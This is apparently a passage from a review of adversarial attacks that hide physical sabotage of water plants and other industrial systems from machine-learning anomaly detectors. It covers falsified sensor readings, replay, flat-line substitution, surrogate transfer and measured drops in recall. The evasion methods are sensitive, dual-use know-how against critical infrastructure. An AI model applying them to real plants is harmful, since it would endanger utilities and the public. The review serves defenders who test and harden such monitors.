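An attacker needs a different strategy against a reconstruction-based detector, because the readings have to fit together. Suppose three pressure sensors along a pipe normally show the same value. A simple detector reconstructs each reading as the mean of all three and raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 0.5.

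A fault pushes the pressure at the first sensor up to 4 while the others stay at 1. The mean is 2, so the error is

$$\frac{(4-2)^2+(1-2)^2+(1-2)^2}{3}=2,$$

and the alarm sounds. An attacker who controls the first sensor's reading can simply report 1, which brings the error to zero. But suppose that reading is out of reach, and the attacker can only falsify the others.

| Readings the monitor receives | Mean | Error | Alarm? |
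|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 (true) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 4, 2.5, 1 (one falsified) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 4, 2.5, 2.5 (two falsified) | 3 | 0.5 | No |
| 4, 4, 4 (two falsified) | 4 | 0 | No |

An attacker who can falsify only one reading gets the lowest error, 1.5, by setting it to 2.5, halfway between the two readings that stay fixed. That error is still too high to silence the alarm. An attacker who can falsify two readings can silence it. Setting both to 2.5 is the smallest change that works, while setting both to 4 gives the lowest error. Lowering the alarm limit to 0.4 would catch the first change but not the second.

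In the last row, the monitor receives one true reading and two false ones that make the true one look normal. It can check only whether the readings agree with each other, not whether they are true, so it would also accept 400, 400, 400.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders, and an older statistical method called principal component analysis, can reconstruct points perfectly at any distance from the normal data. These models project data onto a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that runs through the normal examples. That surface extends indefinitely, and every point on it has zero error. In the three-sensor example, the surface is the line on which all readings are equal. Bouman and Heskes also proved that the same failure can occur in a simple non-linear network, and they observed it in experiments with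 larger ones. An ordinary range alarm on each sensor would catch 400, 400, 400, so such alarms are worth keeping alongside a learned monitor.

Falsified readings need not be extreme. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) argues that a flexible neural network may closely reproduce manipulated readings that stay within normal ranges and resemble process noise. Range alarms would also miss such readings.

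An independent sensor helps because it gives the attacker another reading to make consistent with the rest. In the toy example, as long as there is one reading of 4 and one of 1 that the attacker can't alter, the alarm sounds whatever the third reading is. Two sensors are independent only if access to one doesn't give access to the other. If two gauges send their readings through the same compromised gateway, the attacker can alter both, so they count as one sensor.

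The detector must also give the protected sensors enough weight. Suppose the toy has $n$ sensors, two of which are protected and fixed at 4 and 1. The attacker minimizes the error by setting all the others to 2.5, which gives an error of $4.5/n$. With nine sensors, the error is exactly 0.5 and the alarm does not sound, although the attacker now has to falsify seven readings. Averaging over more sensors reduces the effect of the disagreement between the two protected ones. Comparing those two separately would still show a gap of 3.

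Zizzo and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a monitor trained on the first stage of SWaT, a tank with an inlet valve and two pumps. Their monitor predicted the inflow and water level from recent data and added up the prediction errors over time. It detected an attack meant to overflow the tank. The researchers then left the true flow and level readings alone and changed only the valve and pump states that the monitor received, choosing states that made the rising water look expected. Both error totals fell below their alarm limits. When the false states stopped and the monitor received the real ones, its error jumped. This was a preliminary test of one attack, on recorded data with no operator watching, and it assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the monitor and the process.

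### What the attacker knows

That test is a white-box attack because of the knowledge it assumes. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. Few real attackers would know that much, but a white-box test shows a defender how bad an attack could be. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about how the model works, though they may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and might know which sensors feed the model and what type of model it is, but not its parameters.

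In an industrial system, an attack depends on more than knowledge of the model. Zizzo and colleagues also consider knowledge of the computer network and of how the process will respond. Knowing how the process will respond was crucial in their experiments, because an attacker who can't predict the next few minutes can only choose the best false value for the next time step, which may make later false values harder to hide.

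A black-box attacker can use trial and error. Some methods estimate the gradient from the model's numerical score, while others use only the final verdict to trace the boundary between "normal" and "attack". According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An online service can answer that many quickly, but a monitor that makes one decision every 30 seconds would take more than eight hours to answer 1,000. The process would change in the meantime, and failed attempts could raise alarms. The attacker would also need to see the monitor's output, which may appear only in the control room.

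An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target can train a surrogate model on similar data, carry out a white-box attack on the surrogate and present the result to the real target. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker only 100 files for training the surrogate, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those made with perfect knowledge of the target. The attacker did know the target's features and type of classifier, and labelled the 100 files with the target's verdicts, although true labels worked about as well.

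### Why an attack on one model can fool another

A surrogate is useful only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. The 50-feature classifier suggests why this can happen. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has the right sign for 40 of the target's weights and the wrong sign for ten. The shift of 0.2 then moves the target's score by 0.6 instead of 1.0. That isn't enough to hide a score of 0.8, but a shift of 0.3 would be, because it moves the score by 0.9. An attack can therefore transfer between models that were trained for the same task but differ, and a larger shift can make up for some of the difference.

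Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digit images in half and trained a small network on each half. They then altered images so that the first network misclassified all of them. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these altered images, compared with 2.4% for images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers made the changes roughly two thirds larger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong random noise.

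Transfer also depends on the method of attack. In a comparison of more than a hundred methods, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, created altered images on one network and tried them on others:

| Method | Same network | Similar type of network | Very different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
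| Repeated gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| A newer method designed to transfer | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Attacks that change the input in repeated steps nearly always fool the model they are made for, but they transfer to other models less well than single-step attacks, probably because they exploit peculiarities of that one model. The newer method fools the model it is made for almost as often and transfers far better. Older experiments that found weak transfer may therefore underestimate what a current attacker can do.

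A model can be vulnerable even if attacks built on other models have a low average success rate against it. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images and attacked each with images made using the others, called surrogates. The two attack methods succeeded more than 99% of the time on the model they were designed for, but on average only 7.2% and 19.5% of the time on a different one. The success rate rose to 96.4% when they counted an attack as successful if any available surrogate, with either method, produced an image that fooled the target. It was still 64.5% after they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or its full training set.

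The last two figures are upper limits, since an attacker would have to know which of up to 118 versions of an image to use, or try them all. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks in general are not guaranteed to succeed. The averages are probably closer to the real odds for an attacker who gets one attempt at a water plant. But a defender who tests a monitor with a single surrogate may have picked one that matches the monitor poorly, and Mamede and colleagues conclude that keeping the model and its training data secret does not establish robustness. Models built on the same publicly available starting point were especially likely to share weaknesses.

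Reconstruction-based detectors may share a more basic weakness. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that use an autoencoder's error to tell generated images from real ones. Images altered to fool one detector could also fool another, which they attribute to the principle the detectors share. Transfer between industrial detectors needs to be measured separately, since these detectors work on images. But the three-sensor example suggests one way it could happen. Readings of 4, 4, 4 would pass any monitor that checks only whether the sensors match, even if the monitors use very different models.

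## What limits an attacker in a physical plant?

An attacker in a plant rarely has the freedom of someone altering a photograph to fool a classifier, who can usually change any pixel, see the whole picture beforehand and take as long as they like. Sensors are often far apart, and their readings depend on one another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) also point out in *ConAML* that a false reading must be ready before the sensor takes its next sample. These constraints shrink $\mathcal{X}$, the set of inputs the attacker can present. A calculation that ignores them may find an input that would fool the monitor but that no attacker could deliver.

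### Which signals the attacker can reach

A water utility's pumping station may have its own controller and be kilometres from the reservoir it fills. Erba and colleagues (2019) therefore considered three levels of access. An attacker who controls the central SCADA system can read and change every signal. One who taps the network and compromises one substation can read every signal but change only that substation's. One who compromises only the substation can't read signals from elsewhere, so the false values they send have to agree with readings they can't see.

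An attacker is also more constrained when the false values reach the controllers as well as the monitor. Kravchik and colleagues consider a compromised sensor more realistic than a compromised control network, because a utility can lock up and watch its controllers but not every sensor in the field. Backup sensors often share the same location, protection and supplier, so they may not be independent. But an attacker at the sensor can send only one value to both the controller and the monitor, so that value has to both cause the physical harm and look normal.

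Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, found that having to cause harm without raising an alarm severely limits an attacker. They took 18 SWaT attacks that used false sensor readings and searched for versions that would do the same harm undetected. One attack reported a tank as much fuller than it was, so that the controller would drain it. The search succeeded against a detector that modelled only that tank's level. When the detector modelled one more signal, the only readings the search found that avoided the alarm would no longer have emptied the tank. The conflict between causing harm and avoiding detection is real, although the researchers had only recordings to work with, and a failed search doesn't prove that no readings could do both.

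An attacker between the controllers and the SCADA system avoids this conflict by giving each a different value, which *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) calls a "split view". The attacker must still be able to rewrite reported values. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) notes that two main lines of research on concealment assume the attacker has this ability, and signed telemetry would make it much harder to obtain.

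### Ranges and physical relations

Each false value has to be one that the sensor could report. A pump is either on or off, so if the attacker calculates a value of 0.4, they have to change it to 0 or 1, and either change may make the attack fail. Erba and colleagues' learned attack rounds such values to the nearest permitted state. It also has to set a pump's speed to zero whenever it reports the pump as off.

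Physical laws then tie the readings together. Li and colleagues give the example of three meters measuring electric current, where the current through the first divides between the other two. Suppose they read 10, 6 and 4 amperes. If the attacker changes the readings by $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$, the sum still holds only if

$$\delta_1 = \delta_2 + \delta_3.$$

An attacker who controls all three meters can freely choose how to change two of the readings, and those changes determine the third. One who controls only the first two must change both readings by the same amount, and one who controls a single meter can't change its reading without violating the sum.

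More generally, if normal readings $m$ satisfy a set of linear equations $\Phi m = c$, the false readings must satisfy them too, so

$$\Phi(m+\delta)=c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Phi\delta=0.$$

Each independent equation takes away one of the attacker's free choices. An attacker who controls ten readings linked by four independent equations has six free choices left. Some relations are looser. For example, the flow in a main pipe must be at least the sum of the flows in two of its branches, but it can be larger if there are other outlets.

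Real meters are noisy, so operators must tolerate small mismatches. If the three current meters are allowed to disagree by 0.2 amperes, an attacker who controls one meter can shift its reading by about that much. Li and colleagues argue that this tolerance also lets an attacker work with approximate equations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) extracted such equations from normal SWaT and WADI recordings by finding weighted sums of readings that stay close to zero. The sums stayed around 0.01 in normal operation and grew much larger during attacks. An attacker with good recordings may therefore not need the plant's drawings, although the paper notes that physical relations become harder to identify as a system grows more complex.

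It is less clear how much protection these relations give. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites evidence that detectors reject false data that ignore the relations between channels, but its review of earlier work found no measurement of how much a conservation law narrows the attacker's options. One result from a simulated power grid suggests that the remaining options can be enough to evade detection. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) restricted the attacker to physically possible states of a standard 14-node test grid, and the detector's class-averaged F1 score still fell from 0.97 to 0.33.

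### Smoothness and overlapping windows

A tank's water level can't change abruptly, as the values of neighboring pixels in a photograph can. Suppose the level can move by at most 5 mm a minute, and an attacker wants the monitor to receive a reading of 500 mm when the true level is 790 mm. A sudden drop of 290 mm would look like a fault. To make the decline believable, the attacker would have to start at least 58 minutes ahead.

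Many monitors also examine a sliding window of recent readings, so they use each reading several times. If the window holds three readings taken a minute apart, the reading from 10:02 appears in the windows ending at 10:02, 10:03 and 10:04. An attack calculated separately for each window might require that reading to be 700 mm in the first, 710 mm in the second and 695 mm in the third, but the attacker can send only one value.

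Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, turn this into a definition. A sequence of false windows is consistent if each one differs from the last only in the newest data point and the change made to it. They call the sequence smooth if the classifier's output $C$ also changes little from one false window $\hat{X}_j$ to the next:

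$$\|C(\hat{X}_j)-C(\hat{X}_{j+1})\|_1<\kappa,$$

for some small limit $\kappa$. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) analyses, among other cases, an attacker who can change the same reading again in every new window. This is a useful worst case for a mathematical guarantee, but in a plant it would usually mean rewriting data the monitor already holds.

Fink and colleagues also measured how much an unrealistic attack can distort a test. Their classifier helps operators at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. Before classifying a window, the software rescales it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standard attack tools change the rescaled numbers directly and can create combinations that no sensor signal could produce. The classifier withstood such an attack on only 9.5% of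 test inputs, but the figure rose to 76.7% after the researchers excluded impossible inputs. When they limited the attack to possible inputs from the start, the figure was 79.4%. The classifier's accuracy without an attack was 93.9%.

But consistency doesn't rule out evasion. In a single demonstration, the same team found one small change to a recorded signal that misled the classifier over several neighbouring windows.

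### Knowing the future or rewriting the past

Sliding windows create a timing problem for the attacker. Suppose a monitor predicts the 10:03 reading from those at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02. To make a strange 10:03 reading look expected, the attacker would want to adjust the three earlier ones, but by then the monitor has received them and the plant's historian database has stored them. The attacker must either know at 10:00 what will happen at 10:03 or edit the stored values later and risk leaving the database inconsistent. Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024), in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, describe such attackers as knowing the future or altering the past.

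Many published attacks make one of these assumptions because researchers usually start with a complete recording. An optimisation program can then adjust the 10:00 reading using the one from 10:03, since both are in the file. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker the SWaT recording as a forecast of the plant's behaviour, wrong only by the sensors' random noise. The false readings began up to 400 seconds before the physical attack. They call an accurate model of the plant "a significant requirement" but note that other researchers accept the assumption.

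Even with such a forecast, the calculation is harder than for a still image. Each false reading changes the monitor's next prediction, which the next false reading has to match. In one of Zizzo and colleagues' examples, a step that should have reduced the alarm score increased it, because the predicted readings the attacker was trying to match had also changed.

Kravchik and Shabtai defend the forecast by arguing that an attacker could wait for a familiar point in a repeating process and prepare everything offline. This is plausible for a plant with a fixed production cycle, but less so for a system like WADI, whose creators told them that consumer demand patterns changed hourly. A physical attack also pushes the plant into conditions that recordings of normal operation don't cover, and a forecast learned from those recordings is least reliable there.

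Some attacks need no forecast of the plant. Zizzo and colleagues' simpler method uses only the monitor's own predictions, but it may fail if the alarm also depends on signals the attacker doesn't control. *INTARG* (2026) attacks forecasting models as data arrive, with access to only a limited store of recent readings. The strongest counterexample is *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023), whose attacks completely evaded a wide range of detectors. The method changes only the latest readings, according to the 2024 review, but it requires full knowledge of the detector.

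### Which published attacks could someone carry out?

Erba and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine published attacks for feasibility and found obstacles to five. Two required future readings or changes to stored ones, and a third, by Zizzo and colleagues, required future readings. The other two, including *ConAML*, trained a surrogate model on recordings of the plant under attack. An attacker would have to cause anomalies to get those recordings, and the monitor would probably detect them.

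The reviewers found no comparable obstacle to replay or to three methods from their own group. They were judging their own work, although they had already run one of the three methods live on a testbed. *ConAML* assumes that an attacker can learn a plant's linear relations, which the reviewers also considered impractical. That seems too pessimistic, at least for an attacker who can record all the relevant signals, because such relations have been extracted from SWaT and WADI. The objection about recordings of anomalies is harder to answer.

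They then tested three kinds of concealment in an emulation of C-Town, the water network behind BATADAL. A simulator calculated the tank levels and flows, and emulated controllers exchanged industrial network messages with a SCADA server. The team generated 51 weeks of normal operation, each with its own starting tank levels, demand, packet losses and delays. The detector was a single autoencoder that received 39 signals.

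The paper reports eight physical anomalies but lists seven, three of which the team caused in two different ways. The team ran 25 attacks to conceal these anomalies. Some replayed earlier values, some replayed whole network messages, and others used a neural network to generate normal-looking readings. The table shows results for three of the anomalies.

| Physical anomaly | Concealment | Recall before | Recall after |
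|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 7 runs low | Replayed values, one signal | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Tank 7 runs low | Learned | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Tank 1 overflows | Replayed values, four signals | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Tank 1 overflows | Replayed messages, four signals | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Tank 2 overflows | Replayed values, four signals | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Tank 2 overflows | Replayed messages, four signals | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tank 2 overflows | Learned | 0.25 | 0.11 |

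Replaying values made both overflows easier to detect, because the four replayed signals no longer agreed with the other 35. But replay reduced recall for tank 7, probably because the attack relied on a false level reading that was out of range. When the team drained the same tank by switching off its pumps instead, recall was 0.86 without concealment, almost the same as the 0.85 after replay.

The lowest recall in the table came from a malfunction that the attacker could not have counted on. When the attacker replayed messages for several signals at once, errors in the communication software froze some signals at old values while others replayed as planned. This happened in four attacks, and recall in each was lower than when the attacker replayed only the values.

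Learned concealment of the low tank and the faulty replay of the tank 2 overflow each cut recall by 0.20, but they would look very different to an operator. The detector still flagged 80% of the low-tank attack, compared with 9% of normal time, so that attack was far from hidden. During the replayed overflow, it flagged 5% of both the attack and normal time, so the alarms did not reveal the attack. Even without concealment, the detector had missed three quarters of that overflow.

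### What recordings and emulation leave out

Much of the research on water-system detectors simulates attacks by editing recorded datasets. This assumes the attacker can access the data instantly and deliver every false value perfectly. It also leaves out the plant's reaction to the attack, which a recording can't reproduce.

Practical complications can also help an attacker, as the frozen signals show, so a real attacker might achieve more than results from edited recordings suggest. Those results mainly show which readings a monitor would accept. A monitor that accepts dangerous readings needs fixing, however hard the attack would be to carry out.

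Emulation adds network traffic and controllers that react, but it also has gaps. Erba and colleagues had to pause the simulation while the learned attack collected and altered each round of readings, whereas a real plant would keep running. The communication errors arose in the emulator's software, so real controllers might reject the same messages, disconnect or raise a fault. The study also reports only one result per attack, so a change from 0.86 to 0.85 may be due to chance. The emulated attacker starts with access to the network, so the experiment does not show how hard that access would be to get. It also does not show whether an operator would notice the overflowing tank without the monitor's help.

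## How well has evasion worked against water-system detectors?

By 2020, two groups of researchers had reported very different results. One falsified four of the 82 signals from a water testbed and cut a detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The other attacked its own detectors and concluded that an attacker could stay hidden only by giving up on physical damage. In 2026, researchers who tested 14 detectors drove the accuracy of several to zero. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers allowed the attacker to do, and some from how they counted success.

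### Two early answers

Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder on the BATADAL and WADI datasets. Their attacker deceives the SCADA system and the monitor but not the controllers. They tried two methods besides replay.

In the white-box method, the attacker finds the signal that the detector reproduces worst, tries other values from that signal's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. The attacker repeats this with the next signal until the error drops below the threshold or the tries run out. In the black-box method, the attacker records normal data, trains a separate autoencoder on it and passes the abnormal readings through that autoencoder, which makes them resemble normal operation. Erba and colleagues did not let this attacker query the detector.

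The table shows the detector's recall.

| Signals falsified | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, best four | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, one controller's | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, best four | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, one controller's | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

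For an attacker who controls every signal, replay works at least as well as the other two methods. With fewer signals, replay can make detection easier, because the replayed signals don't match the true ones. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 signals raised recall to 0.94. But replaying four well-chosen WADI signals cut recall to 0.44, so Erba and colleagues' own figures don't support their general conclusion that replay makes detection easier for anyone who controls less than 95% of the signals.

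The recall of 0.12 with four signals is a best case for the attacker. The researchers first ran the attack without limits, then allowed changes only to the signals it had changed most often during each physical attack. A real attacker would be unlikely to control exactly those four. Limiting changes to one controller's signals is a fairer test, and under that limit the white-box attack still lowered recall to 0.12 on WADI but only to 0.34 on BATADAL. When the black-box attacker could both read and change only one controller's signals, recall fell to 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL.

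They also tried both methods live on the WADI testbed, in five manipulations lasting between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none with it. Five short trials in which the attacker controlled every reading are weak evidence of how often concealment would succeed. The trials do show that the calculation is fast enough for live use, since the black-box method took about five milliseconds and the testbed supplied a reading every ten seconds.

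Kravchik and Shabtai reached the opposite conclusion in their 2019 study of SWaT. They tested an autoencoder and a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a sequence of readings. Before any evasion, the detectors had recalls of 0.80 and 0.79 respectively. The attacker had white-box knowledge, but each false reading went to both the controller and the detector. The attacker's search for false readings could fool a model of one tank's level, but adding a second signal to the model forced the search towards readings that no longer drained the tank.

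In the same study, autoencoders behaved like the convolutional network. For some of the 18 attacks, the search could not preserve the physical effect even against a model of a single signal. When the researchers limited each change to 0.05 in normalised units, the search failed in every experiment. They took this as a sign that operators can trust networks trained on physical processes more than networks in less constrained fields, such as image recognition.

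The study offers limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. It gives a few worked examples but doesn't report recall after evasion, so readers can't compare its result with the 0.12 from WADI. Kravchik and Shabtai also warn that the real plant might respond differently from their model.

### Hiding a whole attack with a few sensors

Zizzo and colleagues used a stricter test of concealment, counting an attack as hidden only if their monitor raised no alarm from beginning to end. The monitor was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier readings, and it predicted the next SWaT readings. The false values reached only the monitor, and the attacker had white-box knowledge and the nearly perfect forecast of the plant described earlier.

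The monitor's recall was 0.82 with only flow and level sensors and 0.83 with pumps and valves added. The researchers then counted whole attacks. They merged two pairs of back-to-back attacks, which reduced SWaT's 36 attacks to 34.

| Signals monitored | Attacks detected without evasion | Of those, still detected | Average number of signals falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sensors | 24 of 34 | 1 | 2.87 |
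| 26 sensors, pumps and valves | 29 of 34 | 2 | 3.74 |

In their simpler method, the attacker reports whatever the monitor predicts. If the monitor expects a tank level of 640 mm, the attacker reports 640 mm, so the error for that signal is zero. A second method adjusts the false values over the whole attack to keep every signal's error low. One attack meant to run a tank dry set off alarms on four sensors. Falsifying one tank level silenced all four, because the monitor used that level to predict the others.

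Attacks that disturbed more of the plant were harder to hide. When an attack set off alarms on six or more of the 12 sensors, the attacker had to falsify an average of 5.63 signals to hide it, compared with 1.4 for the rest. Replay did much worse than either of the other methods. With all 26 signals monitored, it required falsifying more than ten signals on average and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could change only sensor readings, replay hid just two attacks, because the replayed flows and levels did not match the true pump and valve states.

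The forecast left out only sensor noise, which caused all three failures in the table, so an attacker at a utility with a rougher forecast would probably fail more often. The study also let the attacker pick whichever signals worked best. It shows how little false data it took to mislead this monitor, but gives much less evidence about whether anyone could supply that data.

### What had the detectors learned?

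An attacker may not need a neural network, a forecast or an optimisation program to evade detection. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tried replay and two even cruder substitutes for true readings: a flat line at the sensor's average, and random values with the sensor's usual average and spread. An attacker could prepare all three in advance from recorded data. The researchers tested four detectors that don't use deep learning, with the following recall.

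| Detector | Data | No concealment | Flat line | Random values | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from normal patterns, one sensor | SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules, all signals | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Linear predictor, one sensor | BATADAL | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine, three sensors | Simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

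The flat line evaded each of the first three detectors for a different reason. The first detector measures how far recent readings lie from the centre of the normal patterns, and a constant average lies close to that centre. The second has rules about what should happen after an event, such as a pump starting, and unchanging readings never trigger those rules. A constant is easy for the linear predictor to predict. Random values vary too much to resemble a tank level or a pressure, but when the researchers halved the spread of the values, the linear predictor's recall also fell to 0.005.

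Replaying or flattening only four of the 43 signals reduced the rule-based detector's recall to about 0.014. Partial replay backfired in the earlier BATADAL results because the autoencoder compares every signal with all the others. In the rule-based detector, the rules that would have caught the mismatch never applied.

The support vector machine, which separates two classes of example by the widest margin it can find, withstood every attack except full replay. Its input combined readings from three sensors with readings from the same sensors 100 time steps later. Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without parts of this input to find out what protected it. Without the later readings, a flat line reduced recall from 0.99 to zero. With only one sensor's current and later readings, every attack succeeded. The protection therefore came from comparing several sensors at different times. It did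 not require examples of attacks in the training data, because a version trained only on normal data also held up.

Not all of these detectors were strong before the attacks, and one had a recall of only 0.28. The researchers rebuilt two of the four from published descriptions, could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI, and read another detector's threshold off a graph. The support vector machine ran on three simulated sensors, and the researchers didn't try a white-box attack on it. Still, testers can try a flat line with almost no effort. The researchers point out that an operator would notice a tank level that never moved, so a monitor that accepts one has a serious gap.

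Working plants usually have simple checks alongside any learned monitor. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both together in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The recurrent networks they targeted predicted readings on SWaT and WADI and added up the errors over time. SWaT also had 23 rules written by engineers. One requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level reads 500 mm or less.

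Standard gradient attacks had limited effect once the rules were in place, because the altered readings broke those rules. Jia and colleagues therefore added a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, to search for pump and valve states that satisfied the rules while the network still gave a wrong answer. Together, the gradient attack and the genetic algorithm cut the detectors' accuracy by over 50% on average without breaking the rules.

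The attacker in this study was an insider who knew everything about the network and could find out whether any given data would pass the rules. The researchers tried to cause false alarms as well as conceal attacks, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show how much recall fell. The rules made the attacker's job harder because the pump and valve states had to fit too, not just the sensor readings.

### Fourteen detectors in 2026

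Those studies are five to seven years old, and each tested a handful of detectors with its own methods. Ghosh and colleagues ran the same attacks on 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Their main attack takes a batch of readings, 60 for SWaT, and shifts one sensor's values by 1% of its range. It also shifts every other sensor by 1% of its own range, upwards if the two normally rise together and downwards if they move in opposite directions. The on/off actuators stay as they are. The attacker submits the altered batch to the detector, repeats the process starting from other sensors, and keeps the version that causes the most wrong answers.

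For a level sensor whose readings span 1,000 mm, the shift is 10 mm. (Read literally, the published algorithm moves the starting sensor twice, for a total of 20 mm.) The attack relies on many small changes adding up, whereas Zizzo and colleagues used a few large ones. The table gives results for ten of the detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
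| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 0.985 | 0 | 0.978 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 0.997 | 0 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Recurrent network | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.701 | 0 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.816 | 0 | 0.801 | 0.0001 |
| Support vector machine | 0.960 | 0.121 | 0.851 | 1 |
| Neural network with smoothing filter | 0.978 | 0.674 | 0.854 | 0.985 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.844 | 0.502 | 0.850 | 0 |
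| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | 0.844 | 0 | 0.850 | 0 |
| Decision tree, BATADAL | 0.683 | 0.002 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Decision tree, BATADAL, adversarially trained | 0.671 | 0.263 | 0.592 | 0.371 |

Recall fell to zero or nearly zero in ten of the 14. The two detectors that had also trained on altered inputs did badly, although this training preserved some of the decision tree's recall. The naive Bayes model ended up less accurate than the version without this training, even though the two scored the same on unaltered data.

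An accuracy of zero means that every classification was wrong. Because the researchers altered both attack data and normal data, the monitor raised no alarms during the attacks and raised false alarms throughout normal operation. Someone trying to hide an attack is unlikely to want false alarms, which would alert engineers, so recall is a better measure of concealment than accuracy.

A result of exactly zero is also surprising for models as different as a random forest and an autoencoder, because the attacker has only one candidate shift per sensor. The code is public, so another team could check what happens to individual batches.

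### A recall of 1 can mean failure

Ghosh and colleagues report that two detectors, the support vector machine and the network with the smoothing filter, remained somewhat robust. They suggest that the support vector machine may have fitted its training data too closely to react to slight changes, though its other scores point to a simpler explanation.

Suppose attacks make up a share $\pi$ of the samples and a monitor flags every sample. It catches all the attacks, so its recall is 1. Only the attacks are correct alarms, so

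$$\text{precision} = \text{accuracy} = \pi.$$

After the attack, the support vector machine's precision and accuracy were both 0.1214. About 12% of the SWaT samples belong to attacks, so the monitor was raising an alarm at every sample. This was complete alarm flooding, and the monitor's output carried no information. Before the attack, by a similar calculation, it had raised false alarms during about 2.6% of normal operation.

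The smoothing filter gave some protection. Recall rose slightly, to 0.985, so the attacker failed to hide the attacks, but precision dropped from 0.957 to 0.269. Those figures imply that the share of normal time flagged rose from about 0.5% to 37%, so operators would have had to find the real attacks among many false alarms.

Erba and Tippenhauer's support vector machine also had a recall of 1 after the flat-line attack, but its false positive rate stayed at 4%, so it was detecting the attack and not just raising more false alarms. Robustness tests that report recall without false positive rates don't distinguish between the two.

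### How much the queries matter

Ghosh and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the model or how it prepares its data. But the attacker does know the correct answers and can test changes against the detector. SWaT has about 25 sensors that the attacker may change, so each minute of data requires about 25 trials, and after each one the attacker learns which readings raised an alarm. At a working plant, failed trials could raise alarms. An attacker with a private copy of the detector could run the trials unseen, but would then know far more than a black-box attacker is supposed to know.

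Timing is also a problem, because the attacker chooses the shift after seeing the whole batch and so needs a minute of readings before altering the first. A constant shift of 1% might be less sensitive to this than the elaborate sequences in earlier work, but the study doesn't test it on data as they arrive.

Gradient attacks built on a surrogate of each detector needed far fewer queries than the main attack. The random forest's surrogate agreed with it on 98% of samples, but the gradient attack only reduced the forest's recall from 0.98 to about 0.71, while the main attack reduced it to zero.

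The two budgets differed. The gradient attacks could change attack samples by only 0.001 in normalised units. But recall still lay between 0.71 and 0.79 when the researchers raised this limit a hundredfold, so the size of the change doesn't explain the gap. Direct feedback from the target probably explains much of it, and the shift that respects correlations between sensors may explain some. A utility can remove that feedback by hiding its monitor's verdicts from attackers.

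### Transfer between industrial detectors

Three of these studies measured transfer. Erba and colleagues had not designed their black-box method for any particular detector, and they tested the data it produced on three detectors trained on BATADAL. The third detector followed a convolutional design that Kravchik and Shabtai (2018) had proposed for SWaT in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*.

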